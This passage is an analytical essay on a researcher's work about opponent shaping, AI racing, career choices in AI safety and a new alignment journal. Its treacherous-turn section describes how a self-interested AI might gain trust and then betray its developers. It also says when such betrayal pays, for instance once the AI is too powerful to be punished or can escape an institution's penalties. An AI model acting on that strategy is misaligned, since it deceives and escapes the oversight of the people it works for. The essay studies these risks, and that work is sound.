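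This fits MacKinlay's account well. Neither agent started with a better model, so a longer memory and a longer horizon were enough to create the imbalance. But the agents were very limited by current standards, since they answered with a single token and did no written reasoning. The experiment also depends on an opponent that keeps training on the results of its games. Many deployed systems have fixed weights, and an agent could shape such systems only through what they learn within a conversation.

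Even when a system keeps training, a single partner may have little influence on it. *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learner usually averages over many games before it updates, so one action in one game barely changes it. A shaper has to push in the same direction across many games. An AI that talks to millions of people could do this more easily than any one of them could do it to the AI.

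### The treacherous turn as one long strategy

MacKinlay suggests that an AI could carry out Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which it deceives its developers and later betrays them, without changing course. The best long-run policy for a self-interested agent with a discount factor γ close to 1 might be to reward a naive opponent until it trusts the agent, and then exploit it. The agent would be friendly at first in order to gain more later, so the same policy would produce both the friendly behavior and the betrayal.

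The selfish agent in the investment task learned a strategy of this kind, and so did M-FOS. Without being told to build trust first, M-FOS began by playing tit-for-tat against the ordinary learner. Once the learner was cooperative enough, M-FOS alternated between extortion and plain defection, and the learner never caught up.

MacKinlay says that the extra term in Advantage Alignment captures this logic, but the term mostly works against betrayal. If the agent whose past advantages add up to +2, again with βγ at 0.5, can now gain 1 by a betrayal that loses its opponent 3, the betrayal scores 1 + 0.5 × 2 × (−3) = −2, so the agent learns not to do it. The term discourages harm more strongly when the shared history is better, and also when γ is closer to 1, because older advantages then count for more.

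The formula yields a treacherous turn only if something outweighs or removes the extra term. The gain from betrayal might be large enough to outweigh it. Or the AI might become so powerful that the opponent's choices no longer affect it. Shaping the opponent would then be pointless, so the extra term would drop out and the same betrayal would score +1. This second case is close to the condition in MacKinlay's statement for the Future of Life Institute, where cooperation lasts only as long as the game repeats. Patience alone doesn't produce the turn. The selfish agent in the investment task also knew which round was the last, and M-FOS also faced an opponent that could learn but couldn't anticipate it.

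MacKinlay doesn't work out when betrayal becomes the most profitable strategy. He leaves that to "future work", naming the discount factor and what each side can observe as conditions to examine. What each side can observe matters a great deal for Bostrom's argument, in which the AI behaves well because people are watching for bad behaviour. The ordinary learner in these experiments adjusted to its latest results without checking for bad behaviour or modelling the other player's plans.

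### Deterrence between equals

MacKinlay is more hopeful about AIs of similar ability. If each agent models the other's learning, one might try to get ahead by modelling the other's modelling, and so on without end. He thinks this escalation stops early, because Foerster and colleagues found that a second-order agent, which assumes its opponent uses LOLA, gained nothing against a LOLA agent. He concludes that trying to dominate another shaper has a negative expected return, and that equals will probably settle into "Mutually Assured Shaping", a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on goodwill. He has a weaker hope of the same kind for pairs of countries, but warns that agents of this kind may need millions of interactions to learn to cooperate.

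The result is real but much narrower than the conclusion. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each. When one switched to second-order modelling, its average fell to −1.17 and the other's to −1.14. This tested only one way of trying to exploit a LOLA agent, in one game. Foerster and colleagues warned that an adversary might do better with global search, which tries many strategies instead of improving one in small steps.

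Lu and colleagues later confirmed the warning. A version of M-FOS trained by small steps roughly tied with LOLA, at −1.03 to −1.02. A version trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variants, averaged −0.73 and pushed LOLA down to −2.09. This second version clearly gained by dominating LOLA, since mutual cooperation would have given it only −1.

Training can produce deterrence between equals, but the evidence doesn't show that this is the likely outcome. A defender of MacKinlay could reasonably point out that M-FOS and LOLA aren't equals, and that two M-FOS agents do cooperate, at about −1.01 each. But those two agents reached cooperation through a special training schedule, in which each began against ordinary learners and only gradually met the other. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because independent training is unstable and depends heavily on where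 the agents start. MacKinlay's other reasons for expecting deterrence are that escalation is very damaging, retaliation is likely to work and a lasting edge is improbable. These are assumptions about the world that no prisoner's dilemma experiment can test.

His account of how deterrence might fail is better supported. He thinks the most likely cause of a catastrophic conflict is miscalculation, where one agent mistakes a near-equal for a weaker opponent and tries to exploit it. Lu and colleagues' results for Chicken show almost exactly this failure, although he doesn't cite them. In their version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins 1 and the other loses 1. If they crash, both lose 100. LOLA agents learn to go straight early, which works against most learners because they give way. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, which means they crashed in about 86% of rounds. *COLA*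 (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape a naive opponent without having to adapt in turn.

With these payoffs, an agent needs to be only slightly overconfident to make the wrong choice. Going straight is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver swerves is above 99%. An agent that puts this chance at 99.5% will go straight, and if the true figure is 90%, it loses about 9 per round on average.

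MacKinlay also worries that agents will pretend to be weaker than they are and lure a near-equal into a disastrous attack. In Chicken this would be foolish, because the deceiver would also be hurt in the crash and would do better by looking determined. Feigning weakness helps only an agent that expects to win the resulting fight with few losses. His remedy, credible signals of strength, makes sense in Chicken, but when the stronger side expects an easy win, it has a reason to withhold them.

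### Institutions for large numbers of agents

MacKinlay's last application is about scale. Reciprocity works between pairs, and a society of AIs would contain a great many pairs. He concludes that opponent shaping has "quadratic complexity", and says this formally demonstrates why pairwise reciprocity fails at scale. He therefore thinks designed institutions, such as laws, markets, social norms and monitoring systems, are likely to be computationally necessary. He would have AI governance focus less on aligning individual agents and more on the rules under which they deal with each other.

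The quadratic figure follows from the many-player version of the Advantage Alignment formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), in which each agent adds up one extra term for each of the others. N agents therefore have N × (N − 1) extra terms in total, which is 90 for ten agents and 999,000 for a thousand.

The formal demonstration fails, however. Earlier in the same post, MacKinlay explains how to avoid most of this computation. Agents trained together can share the networks that estimate advantages, which reduces the training computation to roughly order N. An agent that treats a large population as one average opponent can reduce it further. Even without such methods, each of the thousand agents has to model only 999 others, which may take a lot of computation but is hardly impossible.

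A weaker form of his argument still holds. Shared training requires somebody to control all the agents, and Meulemans and colleagues note that it is impossible when agents must be developed separately. Rival companies would develop their AIs separately. Before his conclusions, MacKinlay writes that he suspects the obstacle is less the computation than the amount of experience each agent would need to learn reciprocity with every other. This is plausible, since two agents that meet once a year have little chance to reward or punish each other, but he doesn't support it with a calculation.

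Institutions could help by pooling that experience in a shared record of who has cheated. An agent could then punish a stranger for cheating others, much as lenders use credit bureaus to identify people who have defaulted on other loans. That solves the problem of numbers, but the institution still needs the power to penalise its strongest member, and an AI that could escape punishment by one opponent might also escape punishment by the institution.

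## Racing, safety spending and the choice of what to work on

The companies and governments that would have to set up such institutions are also competing to build the AI. In a LessWrong comment, MacKinlay recommends an essay on such competition, George Hosu's *The world won't end, but we should be ashamed for trying*. MacKinlay says Hosu asks why people have repeatedly brought a catastrophe closer in order to avoid it. Hosu mainly compares nuclear weapons, which states raced to build, with biological weapons, which they didn't.

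Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. Germany never came close, but the United States had a bomb by July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. The same reasoning could drive an AI race. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that it could cut this to 15% by finishing a more careful project first. Racing then looks safer. But if the rival is building only because it made the same calculation, the two governments have created a risk they could have avoided.

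Biological weapons offered less to the winner of an arms race. They act slowly and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had a nuclear deterrent when it gave up its offensive programme in 1969. But the two cases differ less than Hosu's question implies, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly ran a huge programme. Like nuclear weapons, AI might give a lasting advantage to whoever builds it first, but like biological weapons, it might harm its maker. It also makes money in peacetime, which gives companies a reason to race even if governments would rather not.

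The title of Hosu's essay includes a forecast that the world won't end. MacKinlay recommends the essay for its question about racing but doesn't endorse the forecast. Endorsing it would fit poorly with the fear for his own survival that he expresses in his statement of concern.

### Computing power and the order of events

In another LessWrong exchange, MacKinlay defends an abstract model that adds up the computing power used over time and expresses it as spending. He concedes that it only partly captures software progress. Suppose developers spend $1 billion on computing in each of three years, and better methods double what they can achieve per dollar every year. The third billion then achieves four times as much as the first, and the total is worth $7 billion of first-year computing instead of $3 billion. To include software progress properly, MacKinlay would need to know how much more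 efficient past computing makes later computing, and how much more efficiency can still be gained this way.

He later suggests treating software progress like a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. If each advance directly triggers 0.5 further advances on average, one initial advance produces an expected total of two, counting itself. At 0.9 the expected total is ten, and at 1 or above it has no limit. The forecast would depend heavily on this average, which nobody has measured well.

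A harder problem is that some advances make AI more capable without making it safer. MacKinlay calls the distinction between advances in capability and advances in safety very important and very difficult, and says he chose an abstract model partly to avoid it. People who want to slow AI down can't avoid it so easily. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power away from capabilities research, giving the example of a cut from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. They argue that thorough auditing could limit errors in the reported figures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. But auditors would classify each computing job by its purpose, and a project that counts as safety research can still produce a method that makes AI more capable.

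He also suspects that the order of events matters, including which algorithms arrive alongside which hardware or geopolitical conditions. If so, he says, "the model here would be unhelpful". A reliable way to read an AI's goals would help much more before companies deployed a dangerous system than after, even if total spending were the same. We therefore can't judge from total spending whether safety research will arrive in time, which matters most to someone worried about a first critical try.

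### Whether to change careers

In his most detailed writing on practical choices, MacKinlay asks whether people worried about AI should change jobs. He posted the piece on the EA Forum in 2025 as *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, for Draft Amnesty Week, when members share unfinished work. He later revised it as *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*. He questions the encouragement people get from groups such as 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that steers people towards AI safety work.

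His example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-30s who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She has saved enough to spend six months without pay looking for a job in AI safety. MacKinlay measures the good she does in "donation-equivalent dollars", so a job that does as much good each year as a $100,000 donation has an impact of $100,000 a year. Her search breaks even when

p\* = cρ ÷ (λΔu)

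- p\* is the chance that any one application succeeds.
- c is what the search costs her per year. Six months cost $25,000, so c is $50,000.
- ρ is her discount rate. Unlike the discount factor in the repeated games, a higher number means that she cares less about later years.
- λ is the number of suitable openings per year.
- Δu is how much better the new job is than the old one per year, counting pay, donations and impact.

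MacKinlay puts cρ ÷ λ at about $690 for Alice, which is what we get with 24 openings a year and a discount rate of one-third. If the new job is worth $20,000 a year more to her than the old one, she breaks even with a 3.5% chance of success per application, or about a 34% chance of getting a job from twelve applications. An attempt that will probably fail can therefore be rational for her.

MacKinlay suggests basing the discount rate in this formula on how soon one expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A three-year horizon gives a rate of about one-third. A ten-year horizon gives 0.1, which would lower Alice's break-even chance to about 1%. Shorter timelines make a career change look worse because the new job has fewer years to make up for the search.

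But the formula keeps the value of a year's work fixed, and somebody who expects dangerous AI soon may think that safety work is worth far more now than usual. Alice's discount rate is an input to an example, so it doesn't show when MacKinlay expects dangerous AI. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* is more encouraging. Todd reports an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, and he thinks almost anyone can find some way to help.

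### Who else would do the work

Alice's formula counts all the good she would do in the new job as her contribution, although somebody else would probably have done much of it. To correct this, MacKinlay models a field in which employers always hire the best applicants and asks how much one more applicant adds.

The answer depends on how talent is distributed. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and their potential impact follows an exponential distribution, so some are outstanding but not wildly better than the rest. The average person hired does about 3.3 times as much good as the average applicant would. But a newcomer who gets a job adds only as much good as the average applicant would do, because she displaces someone nearly as good. She would overestimate her contribution more than threefold if she looked only at what people in these jobs achieve.

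The calculation changes if a few candidates are vastly better than everyone else, because a larger pool is more likely to include one. If the pool grows a hundredfold while the number of jobs stays the same, the value of one more applicant falls to a hundredth in the exponential case, but only to a tenth in one of the heavy-tailed distributions MacKinlay's formulas cover. He says nobody has the data to tell which case is closer to the truth.

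He also claims that even applicants who allow for displacement may keep applying long after the field has enough of them. In one heavy-tailed example, the ideal number of applicants is about 11,600, but over 178,000 apply. He explains the gap by comparing Alice's $690 with the $18,000 a year she would stop donating.

Comparing the $690 with the $18,000 is a mistake, because the $690 is Alice's hurdle for a single application, and she makes many, while the $18,000 is a full year of donations. A failed six-month search costs Alice $25,000 and her charities about $9,000. She therefore bears more of the cost than the field does, and if she values impact as highly as the field does, she has reason to give up too early. A separate argument is that too many people may still apply if they ignore displacement.

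MacKinlay's wider conclusion became more cautious between versions. In the draft, he suggested that the field "may be oversubscribed". In the revision, he says that nobody collects the feedback that would reveal whether career advice is doing net harm now, and he doesn't claim that it definitely is. The later claim is better supported. He wants employers to publish how many people apply and how many they hire. He advises mid-career people to apply for a few jobs before they resign, and to stay where they are if a major funder turns down their request for a transition grant.

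He also recommends donating what the search would cost when its value is uncertain, and says this has a guaranteed positive impact. That is true in the model because it measures impact in donations, but a real charity may spend the money badly or be unable to find the people it wants to hire.

One commenter gave only to animal charities but was considering a job in AI safety because it seemed to suit their skills better. MacKinlay replied that "donation-equivalent dollars" had let him sidestep such cases, since the unit hides a lot of personal judgement about what will happen and how much it matters. He doubts that animal welfare and AI safety can always be measured on one scale, and suggests they may involve fundamentally different moral systems. He still thinks expected-value reasoning makes sense at the margin, where a person with limited time and money has to choose somehow.

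In the same reply, he says he learned from the research that he doesn't think enough about substitutability, the extent to which someone else would do the work if a given person did not. This is a change in how he thinks about careers, and it doesn't imply that he now considers the risk from AI larger or smaller. Alice's choice between a safety job and a safety donation hardly depends on the size of the risk, because a larger risk makes both more valuable.

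Substitutability also makes trades possible. An engineer who cares most about animals might do more good in AI safety, while a fundraiser worried about AI might do more for an animal charity. Both causes could gain if the two swapped places. MacKinlay doubts that people make enough of these trades, partly because they can learn so little from job boards about who else is available.

### The Alignment Journal

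People can also avoid competing for existing jobs by founding an organisation, which MacKinlay points out in his post can create several new jobs. He called the draft "my own calculations for myself", and he is now starting the Alignment Journal with Riedel, a senior research scientist at NTT Research. Their September 2026 announcement, *The Alignment Journal*, describes MacKinlay as a former CSIRO scientist.

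Riedel and MacKinlay think alignment research lacks a good venue for peer review. Traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the field, machine-learning conferences favour better benchmark scores over conceptual understanding, and online forum users examine a few popular posts closely but neglect many others. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a related concern, that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

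The journal's most unusual policies concern its reviewers, whom Riedel and MacKinlay planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one proposed schedule, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived within three weeks. An excellent review that arrived within two weeks would earn $1,500, including a bonus for writing a public "reviewer abstract" describing the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. The organisers of a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY tried a simpler version, offering $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The first reports came promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. The trial had no comparison group, and the conference deadlines may have sped up the early reviews as much as the payments did.

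The editors want papers whose main claim "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They are especially interested in ideas that might apply to future superintelligent systems, and they welcome negative results. The journal's scope includes game theory and incentive design, but it is unlikely to review work on AI governance for now, despite MacKinlay's own interest in institutions. A board of eight senior editors makes the scholarly decisions, so an accepted paper is weak evidence of his personal views.

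Riedel and MacKinlay believe existing venues move too slowly for the current pace of AI, and they hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. Other researchers would still need time to use those papers. The project suggests that MacKinlay thinks they have a reasonable chance of getting it, though he could also be preparing for a range of possible dates.

Setting up the journal has taken longer than planned. The team had hoped to take its first submissions as early as April 2026. In a progress report, MacKinlay explained that the hardest part was finding respected board members who had time to volunteer and agreed on the journal's purpose. By early September, the journal was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.
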